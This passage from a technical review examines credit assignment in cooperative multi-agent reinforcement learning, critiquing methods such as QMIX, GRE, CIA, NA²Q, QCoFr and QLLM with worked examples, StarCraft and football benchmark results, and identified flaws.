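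CDS did better than QMIX, QPLEX and two methods that encourage exploration or individuality in three football scenarios and on four of SMAC's hardest maps. On 5m_vs_6m and 3s_vs_5z, it did about as well as the others. Li and colleagues suggest that tasks like these need agents to behave alike. That is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' finding that the Stalkers in 3s_vs_5z chose rather different actions.

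Li and colleagues tested which parts of CDS mattered by removing them one at a time on a football scenario and on the SMAC map corridor, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings. Among the changes to the bonus, removing the term for different action preferences hurt performance least on both tasks. That term pushes the agents' values apart most directly, but it seems to have mattered least.

Another version kept the bonus but replaced the separate networks with one shared network and agent labels. It performed acceptably on corridor but worse than ordinary QPLEX, which also had labels, in the football scenario. Labels were evidently not enough for the agents to develop useful differences in that scenario. This doesn't establish that the agents' values had become too similar, because Li and colleagues compared performance, not values.

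CDS trains its individual values on the team's reward plus the bonus, so an agent may rank an action highly partly because its teammates wouldn't take it. A large gap therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a large effect on the team's task, even apart from the complications that QPLEX adds.

Too much diversity can also damage coordination. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty on the agents' own parts, letting the agents differ freely, performance fell to about the level of QPLEX on corridor and to that of a weaker baseline in football. Later experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest the same. In the table above, the team of four Marines fighting five Marines had the most similar actions, and it did better with a shared network.

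Hu and colleagues also followed four Marines through a battle against three Zealots. The Marines behaved differently from one another while looking for good positions, then more alike as they all fired at the same enemy. After the Zealots broke up the Marines' formation, their behavior diverged again. A single similarity score for the whole battle would average over these stages, so it is better to compute D separately for each. Similar values while the Marines concentrate their fire may simply mean that they are coordinating well.

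## Training the mixing network to give agents distinct credits

The two 2022 papers that found QMIX's credits nearly equal both add a term to the training loss that falls as the agents' credits become easier to tell apart. The mixing network stays monotonic, so IGM still holds. Each method raised win rates in its own paper, but it is much less clear that the new credits are more informative, because a network can reduce either term without learning anything about what each agent contributed.

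### How a credit affects an agent's training

An agent's credit g_i = ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i determines how far its individual value moves when the joint value turns out to be wrong. If training adjusted the individual values directly, with learning rate η, each step would change agent i's value by

2η · (y − Q_tot) · g_i

Suppose the target y is 1 above the joint value, η is 0.01, and two agents have credits of 3 and 1. Their values for the actions they just took rise by 0.06 and 0.02. With credits of 2 and 2, both would rise by 0.04.

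A credit works much like a separate learning rate for each agent. Since no credit is negative, all the agents' values move in the same direction. If one footballer passes well and a teammate runs the wrong way, but the team still scores, training raises the value of both actions, however distinct the credits are. Training can only distinguish the pass from the run over many steps in which the two players' choices vary.

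Unequal credits may also worsen overestimation, which arises because the maximum over noisy estimates tends to pick out those that are too high. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a target is too high, one training step raises the joint value in proportion to the sum of the squared credits. In the example above, the joint value rises by 0.20 with credits of 3 and 1, and by 0.16 with credits of 2 and 2. For a given total, this sum is smallest when the credits are equal, so a penalty that spreads them out could increase overestimation. However, the derivation covers only one step from estimates that were correct beforehand, and a network could also compensate by lowering the total. The paper's proposed remedy includes a regulariser on the weights and biases that the hypernetworks produce, which is meant to restrain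 the credits rather than separate them.

### The gradient entropy penalty

Zhao and colleagues add their measure of equality, the normalised gradient entropy H, directly to the loss:

loss = (y − Q_tot)² + λ · H

H is 1 when all credits are equal, so lowering it makes them less equal. The method is called gradient entropy regularisation (GRE). The penalty updates only the mixing network's parameters, so it affects the agents indirectly, by changing the size of their later updates.

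Its effect on each credit follows from the derivative of H. If p_i is agent i's share of the total credit G, and n is the number of agents, then

∂H/∂g_i = −(log p_i + H · log n) / (G · log n)

Training moves against this derivative, so it raises every credit whose share is above n^(−H) and lowers the others. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.36, so the first agent gains credit and the other two lose it. The formula has no term for what the agents did. The derivative is zero if the credits are exactly equal, but if they are slightly unequal, the penalty enlarges the existing differences, which early in training come mostly from the random initial weights.

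The penalty is also very small. Zhao and colleagues chose λ from 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001. Since H never exceeds 1, the largest of these adds at most 0.001 to the loss, about as much as a TD error of 0.03. Such a small penalty can still matter because the TD loss often does not counteract it. The section on monotonic mixing described three versions of a two-agent team, with credits of 3 and 1, 1 and 1, or 6 and 1. All three have the same decisions and the same TD loss, but GRE penalises the version with 6 and 1 least.

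Each method had five training runs per task. GRE's returns were similar to ordinary QMIX's in the two grid games, Lumberjacks and TrafficJunction10. GRE learned faster than QMIX on 3s5z, MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m, reaching a similar win rate on the first and a higher one on the other two. Entropy on MMM2 fell, but the plotted curves stay above 0.92. By the conversion used earlier, the typical spread of credits is therefore at most about 60 per cent of their mean, compared with 24 per cent at ordinary QMIX's median entropy.

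The MMM2 result casts doubt on the paper's explanation, because QMIX-simple, which forces all credits to be equal, also beat QMIX on that map. If making credits more equal and making them less equal both help, the gain probably comes from something else, such as easier optimisation or extra tuning, since λ was searched over while ordinary QMIX kept its default settings.

### Contrastive identity-aware learning

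Liu and colleagues object that GRE separates credits only within a single time step, although an agent's role may become apparent only over a whole episode. Their method, contrastive identity-aware learning (CIA), works as follows:

1. Take an episode and compute each agent's credit at every time step. Agent k's credits form a list x_k, with zeros at the end if the episode finished early.
2. Give each agent an identity vector w_k of the same length. It starts with random entries, and training adjusts it.
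3. Score every pairing of an identity vector with a credit list by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives w_k · x_j.
4. For each identity vector, turn its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and penalise a low probability for the owner's credit list.
5. Add the average penalty, multiplied by a weight α, to the TD loss.

The penalty in step 4 is the InfoNCE loss, a standard tool for teaching a network which items belong together:

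loss for agent k = −log( e^(w_k · x_k) / (e^(w_k · x_1) + … + e^(w_k · x_n)) )

Suppose two agents play an episode of two steps. Agent 1's credits are 3 and then 1, agent 2's are 1 and then 3, and their identity vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Agent 1's vector scores 2 with its own credits and −2 with agent 2's, so the correct match gets a probability of 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. If both agents had credits of 2 and 2, every score would be 0, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss would be log 2, or 0.69. In general, log n minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between credits and identities, which is how much an observer can learn from the credits about which agent they belong to.

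However, the loss can be low even when the agents' credits differ only slightly. If agent 1's credits were 2.01 and 1.99, and agent 2's were 1.99 and 2.01, identity vectors a hundred times longer would give the same scores of 2 and −2. The loss as defined doesn't limit the vectors' length. Practitioners who use CIA should therefore check the differences between credits directly.

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse matching problem, in which the network receives one credit list and has to identify which agent it belongs to. This version performed about as well as CIA on 10m_vs_11m and 2c_vs_64zg, but much worse and less consistently on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

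### Alternating credits in Turn

The best evidence that separated credits can be meaningful comes from Turn, the game in which two agents alternately eat apples of their own colour. The grid is five by five, and each agent sees only a three-by-three area. An episode lasts 100 steps, agent 1 always goes first, and the next apple appears only when the current one is gone. Besides the rewards described earlier, the team loses a point whenever the free agent runs into the border.

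QMIX earned a higher return with CIA than without it, and in a plotted episode the two agents' credits rose alternately, following whose turn it was. This pattern makes sense because the free agent's choices can win or delay 10 points, while the trapped agent can lose at most 1. It is also more informative than a fixed difference, because rescaling one agent's values cannot make its relative credit rise and fall with the turns. The contrastive loss didn't require alternation, since giving agent 1 more credit throughout the episode would have made it just as identifiable. The TD loss presumably moved the credits towards the pattern that suits the task.

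But the plot shows only one episode, and Turn is a favourable case for CIA. Agent 1 always starts, so knowing whose turn it is largely identifies the agents. If a coin toss decided who started, and credits simply followed the turn, each agent's credits would show agent 1's current pattern half the time and agent 2's the other half. The credits would then no longer identify the agents, and the CIA loss would stay at log 2 or above. To lower it, the network would have to add a difference unrelated to the turn. Running this version of the game would be an easy test of whether CIA's credits still follow the task when doing so does not lower the loss.

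### Results on six StarCraft maps

Liu and colleagues also tested CIA on six SMAC maps by adding it to QMIX and to QPLEX, and included GRE in the comparison. The table gives average win rates over the last 500,000 training steps, with the standard deviation across five runs.

| Map | Allied units | QMIX | GRE | QMIX with CIA | QPLEX | QPLEX with CIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 0.89 ± 0.11 | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.82 ± 0.04 |
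| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.18 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.88 ± 0.04 |
| 7sz | 7 Stalkers, 7 Zealots | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.29 ± 0.10 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 0.36 ± 0.36 | 0.12 ± 0.28 | 0.49 ± 0.16 | 0.13 ± 0.29 | 0.63 ± 0.28 |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 0.58 ± 0.40 | 0.56 ± 0.40 | 0.80 ± 0.17 | 0.38 ± 0.22 | 0.27 ± 0.13 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 0.38 ± 0.34 | 0.09 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.21 | 0.55 ± 0.31 |

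GRE did worse than ordinary QMIX on five of the six maps. This is weak evidence that GRE does harm, because results varied so much between runs and the comparison comes from the designers of a rival method. But it does suggest that GRE's benefits don't carry over readily to maps other than those its own paper emphasised.

CIA raised the average in ten of the twelve comparisons. The paper's learning curves make the gains look more certain than they are, because their error bands show 50 per cent confidence intervals. Such an interval misses the true average half the time and is about a third as wide as a conventional 95 per cent interval.

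Tuning is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues searched eight values of α, from 0.005 to 1, and used different values for different maps and for QMIX and QPLEX. Even if α had no effect, the best of eight five-run averages would beat a typical average by more than 0.2 through luck alone on the three hardest maps, where QMIX's win rate has a standard deviation of 0.34 to 0.40. If α was chosen using the same runs that were reported, luck could explain QMIX's whole gain on 6h_vs_8z (0.13) and most or all of its gain on corridor (0.22). Luck could hardly explain the gain of 0.49 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the five runs with CIA also had similar results.

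Earlier tuning results fit this reading. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports best median win rates of 100 per cent on corridor and 93 per cent on both 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z for a tuned QMIX with no credit penalty. In a separate comparison, which gave every method the same kind of hyperparameter search, VDN reached 98 per cent on corridor and QMIX 100, while on 6h_vs_8z VDN reached 87 per cent and QMIX 84. So equal credits are good enough for those two maps. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, however, VDN reached only 43 per cent and QMIX 75. A case for distinct credits therefore looks strongest on that map, although these figures aren't directly comparable with the table because the training set-ups and scoring methods differ.

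The mix of units on a team doesn't explain where CIA works, although the paper says that CIA helps most with heterogeneous agents. The paper classes every map except 10m_vs_11m as heterogeneous, but the allied team has more than one type of unit only on 7sz and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. QMIX with CIA did slightly worse than QMIX on 7sz and far better on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

Liu and colleagues also illustrate tactics that CIA teams learned. On corridor, one Zealot runs off and draws most of the enemies after it while the other five Zealots surround the rest. This is clearly a division of labour, but the illustrations show only movements and attacks, so a reader can't tell from them whether the Zealot that ran off had a distinctive credit at the time.

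### Whether distinct credits are easier to read

The level-2 and level-1 foragers can collect a level-3 item only together, so both are indispensable and equal credits would describe the situation well. Either penalty would still push their credits apart. Someone who saw credits of 3 and 1 would conclude that one forager mattered more, when the penalty had produced the difference.

Another problem is that CIA trains credits to reveal identity and then offers them as a measure of contribution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), which concerns credit in the training of language models, warns against this kind of merger, arguing that information gain and causal contribution are different quantities that researchers should not combine into one unspecified "credit". It defines contribution by comparing the return after an agent's action with the return after a stated alternative, starting from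 the same restored situation and with the same rules for what happens next. Neither penalty makes such a comparison.

CIA also ties each identity vector to the same agent throughout training. If two identical Stalkers take turns luring the enemy, depending on which is closer when the battle starts, a useful credit would depend on which one is luring, whatever its identity vector. *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) partly addresses this. It uses contrastive learning to represent each agent's role from that agent's local information, then uses attention to select among these roles based on the global state when setting the mixing weights. Two agents that exchange roles could then, in principle, exchange credits. However, a distinctive role doesn't show how much an agent contributes, since the agent may play it badly.

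A penalty can even make the individual values harder to read. If it shrinks one agent's mixing weights, that agent's values can grow to compensate, making the agents' action gaps differ in scale for reasons unrelated to the task. For a team trained with either penalty, it is therefore safer to report how much the joint value changes when one agent switches actions.

### When to use a penalty and when equal credits are correct

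A penalty is reasonable when the aim is to win more often and QMIX trains unreliably, as it did on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Because the penalty is another setting to tune, a fair comparison would include a QMIX tuned equally thoroughly, and QMIX-simple to show whether unequal credits are needed. The case for a penalty is stronger if there is evidence that the agent whose decision matters most changes over time, as it does in Turn.

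It also helps to ask whether the task rewards differences between agents. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, point out that methods for promoting diversity assume that diversity is an advantage in the task, and work out when it is. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks, the efforts put into each task determine its score, and the team's reward combines the scores.

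Suppose two agents share two tasks, and their reward is the lower of the two task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort any one agent makes, two specialists earn a reward of 1, twice the 0.5 earned by two agents that both split their effort evenly. If the score is instead the average effort, both teams earn 0.5 and specialising gains nothing. But if agents can't split their effort, specialising helps even with averaging, because two identical agents would leave one task undone. A Marine choosing a single target can't split its effort. However, Amir and colleagues also find that separate policies lose their advantage when observations are rich enough for one shared policy to produce different behaviour.

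Their criterion is about behaviour, so it is easier to use it to rule out a penalty than to justify one. If agents gain nothing by behaving differently, there is no reason to force their credits apart. Even when they would gain, VDN agents may still learn to behave differently with credits that are always equal, as in Fetch, where each of the two agents learned to value its own deliveries.

Equal credits sometimes clearly misrepresent what each agent contributes. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a group of three in which two agents contribute nothing but receive the same credit as the third, because all three share the reward. Under VDN, these two would have a derivative of 1, like their teammate. But their action gaps would be close to zero, so a reader could identify them without any penalty.

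The same example is a good control for anyone who wants to interpret penalised credits. They can add an agent whose actions have no effect, train several times with different random seeds, and check whether that agent's credit is consistently low. They can then do the same with two interchangeable agents. If one of them gets more credit in every run, something in the set-up favours it. If the favoured agent changes from seed to seed, the penalty has been enlarging random differences.

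## Choosing a mixing function whose terms can be read

A credit penalty changes what QMIX's mixing network learns, but the network stays as hard to read as before. Some researchers have instead replaced it with a function that a person can take apart, so that the joint value is a sum of terms and each term belongs to one agent or one group. The agents themselves don't change, so a readable mixing function can show how a Stalker's retreat entered the team's estimate, but not what in the Stalker's history made retreating look better than firing. (Methods that build the individual values from decision trees or concepts try to answer that.)

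### Attention weights in Qatten

The simplest readable function after VDN's sum is a weighted sum. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Qatten*, compute

Q_tot = c(s) + Σ_h w_h(s) · (λ_1h · Q_1 + … + λ_nh · Q_n)

Each h is an attention head, a small module that compares the state with each agent's features, such as position and health. It gives the agents positive weights λ that add up to 1. Qatten has four heads. The head weights w_h are all 1 in the basic version, and a network sets them on the hardest maps.

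An agent's credit is w_h · λ_ih added up over the heads. Unlike in QMIX, it doesn't depend on anyone's individual value. If a Stalker's credit is 0.5, a gap of 0.1 between retreating and firing is worth 0.05 of joint value whatever its teammates do. (On the map MMM2, the attention also receives the individual values, which removes this property and the guarantee that the function is monotonic.)

On 5m_vs_6m, the plotted weights were nearly equal until only one Marine was left alive, and that Marine then received the most weight. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, some heads gave the Stalkers more weight early in the battle. QMIX's gradient entropy showed a similar pattern, with more uneven credits in mixed teams than in all-Marine teams.

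The weights add up to 1 but are still partly arbitrary, because rescaling the agents' values can change them, as it does QMIX's credits. Explanations based on the weights also need checking. Yang and colleagues attribute Qatten's 97 per cent win rate on bane_vs_bane, against 62 per cent for QMIX, to its concentrating on the four Banelings. But independent learners, which have no credit assignment, also won 97 per cent there.

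The paper justifies the weighted sum by showing that it can approximate any joint value near the best joint action. The proof assumes continuous actions, but a StarCraft unit chooses from a short list. Like VDN's sum, a weighted sum can't fit the two-step game's table of 0, 1, 1 and 8.

### Shapley values in SHAQ

Mahjoub and colleagues compared Agent Importance with Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which the best achievable reward rises when that agent joins the team, taken over all possible orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

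Suppose a level-2 forager and two level-1 foragers stand next to a level-3 item worth 3 points. The level-2 agent makes the group strong enough to collect the item whenever it arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 4/6 × 3 = 2. Each level-1 agent does so in only one order, when the level-2 agent arrives first and it arrives second, so its value is 0.5. The three values add up to the reward. Agent Importance would give 3, 0 and 0, because the team can collect the item without either one of the level-1 agents but not without the level-2 agent.

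For a real team, this calculation requires the reward that every sub-team could have earned, which ordinary training doesn't reveal. *SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains individual values under conditions derived from the theory. The joint value is again a sum. An agent's value counts in full if it takes its top-ranked action and is multiplied by a learned factor if it takes any other. When every agent takes its top-ranked action, the individual values add up to the joint value, which QMIX's don't.

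Agents that all act optimally can have different Shapley values. The three foragers above all do the best they can, yet their values are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The theory's prediction that optimal agents have equal values, whatever their roles, therefore can't hold for Shapley values in general. The equal split is one solution of the paper's equation, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

In a battle between two teams of three Marines, SHAQ assigned a value of 0.84 to a Marine that was facing away from the enemy and out of range, and higher values to the two that were firing. Wang and colleagues treat 0.84 as close to zero, the Shapley value of an agent that adds nothing. The order is sensible, but for top-ranked actions SHAQ has the same loss as VDN, so the levels of the agents' values are just as unconstrained, which makes comparisons between agents weak.

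### One function per agent and per pair in NA²Q

NA²Q, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, borrows from generalised additive models. These are statistical models that predict an outcome by adding up separate functions of the inputs, so that a person can plot each function. NA²Q has one function for each agent and one for each pair:

Q_tot = f_0(s) + Σ_i α_i · f_i(Q_i) + Σ_{i<j} α_ij · f_ij(Q_i, Q_j)

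With one function for each agent and each pair of agents, three agents need six functions and ten agents need 55. Covering every possible group among ten agents would take 1,023. Each f_i or f_ij is a small network with non-negative weights, and all the α are positive, so the joint value is monotonic and IGM holds.

An attention module computes the α from the state and a short code for each agent, which an encoder network produces from that agent's history. The α add up to 1 across all the terms. The paper calls them credits, but the derivative of the joint value with respect to an agent's value also depends on the slopes of that agent's functions.

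A reader can therefore plot how each agent's value enters the joint value and draw a heat map for each pair. In one foraging example, α was only 0.02 for agent 1 and 0.03 for agent 2, but 0.10 for the pair. The paper takes this as a sign that the two had learned to collect food together.

NA²Q performed at or near the top against nine other methods on two foraging tasks and twelve SMAC maps. Its advantage was clearest on 6h_vs_8z, where almost all the others failed to learn a good strategy. The tuned QMIX from the previous section also did well on that map, however. NA²Q's performance rose as the maximum number of agents per function increased from one to two to three, but Liu and colleagues stopped at pairs because functions of more than two agents are hard to plot.

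### What the terms leave undetermined

Many different sets of contributions give the same joint value, even though the sum looks like a breakdown of the team's value. In the additive game from the section on VDN, the team earns 8 when both agents choose A. Their individual values for A are 5 and 3, and suppose each α is 1/3.

| Version | Agent 1's term | Agent 2's term | Pair's term | f_0 | Joint value |
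|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All in the pair | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Functions lowered | 1 | −1 | −4 | 12 | 8 |

The second version sets f_12 to 3(Q_1 + Q_2) and the other functions to zero. The agents would seem to achieve nothing except by cooperating, even though they don't interact in this game. The third version subtracts 12 from every function in the first and adds 12 to f_0. These changes cancel exactly because the α add up to 1, but they make agent 2 seem to harm the team. All three versions have the same training loss, and nothing else in the method favours the first.

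Some quantities, such as the drop of 6 in the joint value when agent 1 switches to B, are the same in every version. A reader can get this figure from QMIX too, by running its mixing network twice. NA²Q's advantage is in reading interactions. In NA²Q, how much agent 2's choice changes the effect of agent 1's choice depends only on their shared function and its α, whereas in QMIX it can also depend on what a third agent does.

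### What the masks show

NA²Q also produces a mask for each agent, with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature of the agent's observation. The paper interprets the mask as showing where the agent is "looking" when it decides. A decoder network generates the mask from the agent's code and is trained to keep the masked observation close to the original while keeping the mask small.

For a single feature of size o with mask value M, ignoring the limits of the encoder, this amounts to minimising

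(1 − M)² · o² + M

The minimum is at M = 1 − 1/(2o²), or at 0 if o² is below one half. So an ideal mask picks out features with large numbers, whether or not they affect the decision. The trained masks don't follow this rule exactly. In one battle, the mask on a unit's health rose as the unit lost health. This rise may well tell us something about the unit's history. But the agent's value network receives the full, unmasked observation, so we can't tell from the mask which features led a Stalker to retreat.

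### The Stalker with the negative contribution

The paper's most detailed interpretation is of 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers have to kite the Zealots, which means leading them around and shooting them from a distance. At one moment, agent 2 was kiting and its own term was 1.089, which the paper explains by the importance of kiting. Agents 1 and 3 were attacking one enemy together, and the term for their pair was much larger than the terms for the other pairs.

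Liu and colleagues then trained ten models with different random seeds, collected 32 battles from each, and plotted every agent's term against its individual value. Most values for agents 1 and 3 were around 3.00, with positive terms. Most terms for agent 2 were negative. The paper suggests that agent 2 concentrates on kiting and so dies earlier, which adds many low values from time steps after its death.

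Kiting thus explains both a high contribution and a negative one. The two explanations are compatible if agent 2 contributes a lot while alive and little after it dies, and the paper shows one battle where this happened. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* also shows agent 2 kiting at the start of a battle on this map, so it may kite because of where it starts.

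But the paper doesn't test the explanation on the ten models. It doesn't report how often agent 2 did the kiting, or when each Stalker died. Removing the time steps after each death would show whether agent 2's terms stay negative. The plotted functions varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.124, but this consistency doesn't explain why agent 2's values lie where they do. The sign also means little, because when the functions have ordinary bias terms, lowering them all and raising f_0 can make any agent's term negative, as the table shows.

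### Continued fractions in QCoFr

Pairs can't capture a tactic that needs three agents at once, and adding a function for every group is impractical in large teams. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* proposes QCoFr, which uses continued fractions to include larger groups. Its building block is a ladder:

ladder(Q) = 1 / (w_1·Q + 1 / (w_2·Q + … + 1 / (w_d·Q)))

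Q is the list of individual values, and each w·Q is a weighted sum of them. The depth d is the number of these weighted sums. The joint value is a weighted sum of several ladders, with positive weights α that sum to 1. A network computes α from the state and a compressed version of each agent's memory. The compression is trained to keep what helps predict that agent's best action and discard the rest.

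Each level of a ladder needs one weight per agent, so the number of weights grows linearly with the number of agents. With ten agents and a depth of 4, each ladder has 40 weights.

A depth-2 ladder for two agents is short enough to expand by hand. If all the weights are 1 and S = Q_1 + Q_2, then

1 / (S + 1/S) = S / (1 + S²) = S − S³ + S⁵ − …

S³ = Q_1³ + 3Q_1²Q_2 + 3Q_1Q_2² + Q_2³

The products of Q_1 and Q_2 are the interactions. They come from just four weights, so the method needs few parameters. But the expansion doesn't contain the simplest interaction, Q_1Q_2. In the published formula, reversing the sign of every individual value reverses the sign of the ladder, so only terms of odd total degree can appear. Including a Q_1Q_2 term would require changing the formula, for example by adding a constant to each weighted sum. The paper proves that depth d reproduces interactions up to order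 d, but the proof uses powers of 1/Q for a single variable, so it doesn't show that the ladder can produce Q_1Q_2.

The expansion is also valid only when S is between −1 and 1. At S = 2 the ladder equals 0.4, but the series 2 − 8 + 32 − … diverges. The coefficients can therefore be misleading about what the network does with large individual values.

### Whether QCoFr satisfies IGM

To ensure IGM, QCoFr replaces each reciprocal 1/z with 1/max(|z|, δ), where the small positive number δ prevents division by zero. The paper argues that this works because the activation is never negative. That isn't enough to make the function monotonic, because the reciprocal of a positive number falls as the number rises.

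The depth-2 ladder above gives a counterexample. It rises until S = 1 and then falls. Suppose each agent values A at 1 and B at 0.5:

| Joint action | S | Joint value |
|---|---|---|
| Both take A | 2 | 0.40 |
| One takes A, the other B | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| Both take B | 1 | 0.50 |

Both agents choose A, but the joint value is highest when both choose B. IGM therefore fails, even though all the weights are positive and no output is negative. At depth 1, the function decreases as the weighted sum increases above δ. If the sum stays below −δ, the absolute value makes the function increase with the sum, so IGM holds, but the design doesn't keep the sum below −δ.

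A trained network could still happen to satisfy IGM for the values its agents actually use. In the paper's tests on three SMAC maps, the version without the supposed constraint did as well as the version with it, or slightly better. That is unsurprising if the constraint doesn't guarantee IGM, and the unconstrained version of QMIX described earlier also learned well. But without the guarantee that VDN and QMIX provide, a reader has to check that an agent's top-ranked action belongs to the best joint action before interpreting the agent's ranking.

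### Results and readings for QCoFr

QCoFr was competitive on two foraging tasks, best on almost all of the six SMAC maps and clearly best on three SMACv2 scenarios. A version whose ladders each took only one agent's value did much worse, especially on 6h_vs_8z. NA²Q still trailed QCoFr on three very hard maps after the researchers gave it QCoFr's compressed memories. Both comparisons suggest that modelling larger interactions helps the team learn. However, the researchers chose a ladder depth of 2, 4 or 6 for each map, while the other methods kept shared default settings. Depth 2 was best on 2c_vs_64zg and 3s_vs_5z, and performance fell when the ladders were too deep.

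Unlike QMIX, QCoFr gives the reader a ranked list of coalitions. In a battle on 5m_vs_6m, the depth-2 network scored the pair of agents 3 and 4 at 3.884 and the pair of agents 3 and 5 at 3.339. The agents in each pair were firing at the same enemy. Agent 1, which had withdrawn with low health, scored 0.552. In another example, the depth-4 network ranked the coalition of agents 1, 3 and 4 first. The paper doesn't apply both networks to the same moment, so it doesn't show whether the ranking changes with depth.

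The scores are the coefficients of the expanded products, so they also change when an agent's values are rescaled. The list of coalitions grows quickly too. Five agents at depth 4 can form 30 coalitions of up to four members, and the paper shows only the top five. None of these coefficients explains why agent 1's network gave withdrawing a higher value.

### What these papers found in VDN and QMIX

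The QCoFr paper also directly measures how similar individual values are, which corrects the earlier statement that a brief search found no such measurement. It gives the agents the same observation and computes the cosine similarity of their values. The similarity stayed close to 1 for VDN and QMIX but was lower for QCoFr. The paper concludes that VDN and QMIX give agents homogeneous preferences.

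The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. If all the agents' values are high on average, that alone can push cosine similarity towards 1, and the paper doesn't mention subtracting each agent's average first. QCoFr's ladders combine individual values quite differently from a sum, so its values may have a different average level. Subtracting the averages is easy, and until somebody does it, the result can't distinguish similar preferences from a shared baseline.

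Wang and colleagues observed that the values VDN, QMIX and QPLEX assigned to the agents' best actions were almost identical across agents in the three-Marine battle, but not in more complicated battles. So at least some VDN and QMIX teams have nearly equal values, but the similarity seems to depend on the task. Nearly equal values may also be correct for three identical Marines in similar positions.

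### Credit formulas written as code

The fixed formula in *QLLM* goes furthest towards a mixing function that people can read, because it is a short program. The program computes

Q_tot = Σ_i weight_i(s) · Q_i + bias(s)

In the main experiments, the procedure for writing it is:

1. One language model receives a description of the task, including what each entry of the state means, and writes three candidate functions.
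2. The system runs each candidate on sample inputs and returns any error messages to the model for correction.
3. A second language model compares the working candidates with the task description and selects one. It doesn't see how well agents trained with them would perform.
4. The selected function goes back to the first model as a reference, and the cycle repeats for three rounds.

QLLM outperformed QMIX and shortened training on SMAC from about 9 hours to 5.4. Writing the code took roughly 15 minutes per round. Without the second model and the repeated rounds, QLLM was only slightly better than QMIX on the SMAC maps.

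With fixed weights, training can't rescale an agent's values and adjust its weight to match, so the weight times the action gap is a definite amount of joint value. But the weight alone isn't evidence of what the agent contributed, because somebody chose it before training began. If an agent whose choice matters a lot has a small weight, its action gaps can grow to compensate.

The prompt for the SMAC maps also includes tactical advice to give higher weights to Stalkers that attack while keeping their distance from the Zealots, and usually lower weights to units whose weapons are recharging. A formula that follows this advice reflects the researchers' idea of good play rather than something the agents discovered.

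### A bug in the football formula

The paper prints the whole function for a football scenario with three attackers and a goalkeeper against one defender and a goalkeeper. The function is supposed to favour a player who carries the ball near the opponent's goal, but the printed code doesn't do that.

Three entries of the state record who has the ball. According to the task description, the first stands for nobody, the second for the agents' own team and the third for the opponents. The code sets `my_team_has_ball` to true when the first entry is the largest, which is when nobody has the ball. It then looks up the ball carrier in entries that the description marks as invalid for this scenario.

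The effect is large. Suppose a player has the ball 0.5 from the goal, with a teammate level on each side, 0.3 from the ball, and the goalkeeper 1.5 behind. With correct inputs, the formula would give the carrier about 97 per cent of the total weight. If the simulator encodes possession as described, the code as printed treats the team as defending and weights the players by their closeness to the ball. The carrier then gets about 32 per cent, each nearby teammate 25 and the goalkeeper 17.

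The paper reports that QLLM still beat its baselines in football. If the experiments used the printed function, the tactical logic the paper describes can't explain the result, and a fairly even weighting was enough to beat the baselines. That makes the missing comparison with equal weights more important.

Readable code made it possible to find this error, and a comparable fault in QMIX's hypernetworks would be far harder to trace. But the variable names and the paper's captions describe what the function should do, and someone who relied on them would misread every attack. It is safer to run the function on a few constructed states, such as one where a known player has the ball, and compare the weights with the description. This test should include a check for negative weights, which the method allows and which would break IGM. Even a correct formula would not explain why the carrier's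 own network ranked a pass above a shot.

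## Building individual values from decision trees or concepts

Readable mixing functions, such as those of NA²Q and QCoFr, don't explain an agent's own choice, because that choice is based on the agent's individual value. This value depends only on the agent's own history, as *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* notes. In most teams, a recurrent network computes it. VDN has no mixing network, so all its parameters are in the network its agents share, which has 28,297 parameters even on 3m, a battle between two teams of three Marines.

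MIXRTs and ELV try to make the computation of individual values readable. MIXRTs uses decision trees, and ELV uses learned concepts. CMQ also uses concepts, but in the mixing network, where they can't affect a trained agent's choice.

### Following an observation down a tree

An ordinary decision tree applies a yes-or-no test at each branching point and sends the case left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A soft decision tree sends part of the case each way. In the recurrent version that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) propose in *MIXRTs*, the share going left at branching point j is

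p_j = σ(w_o · o + w_h · h + b)

Here o is the agent's observation, h is its memory from the previous step, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each branching point has its own weights w_o and w_h and bias b, and it uses every feature.

An invented tree with four leaves shows how this becomes an action value. Suppose a Stalker's health is 0.3, the nearest enemy is at distance 0.2, and the memory is 0.5.

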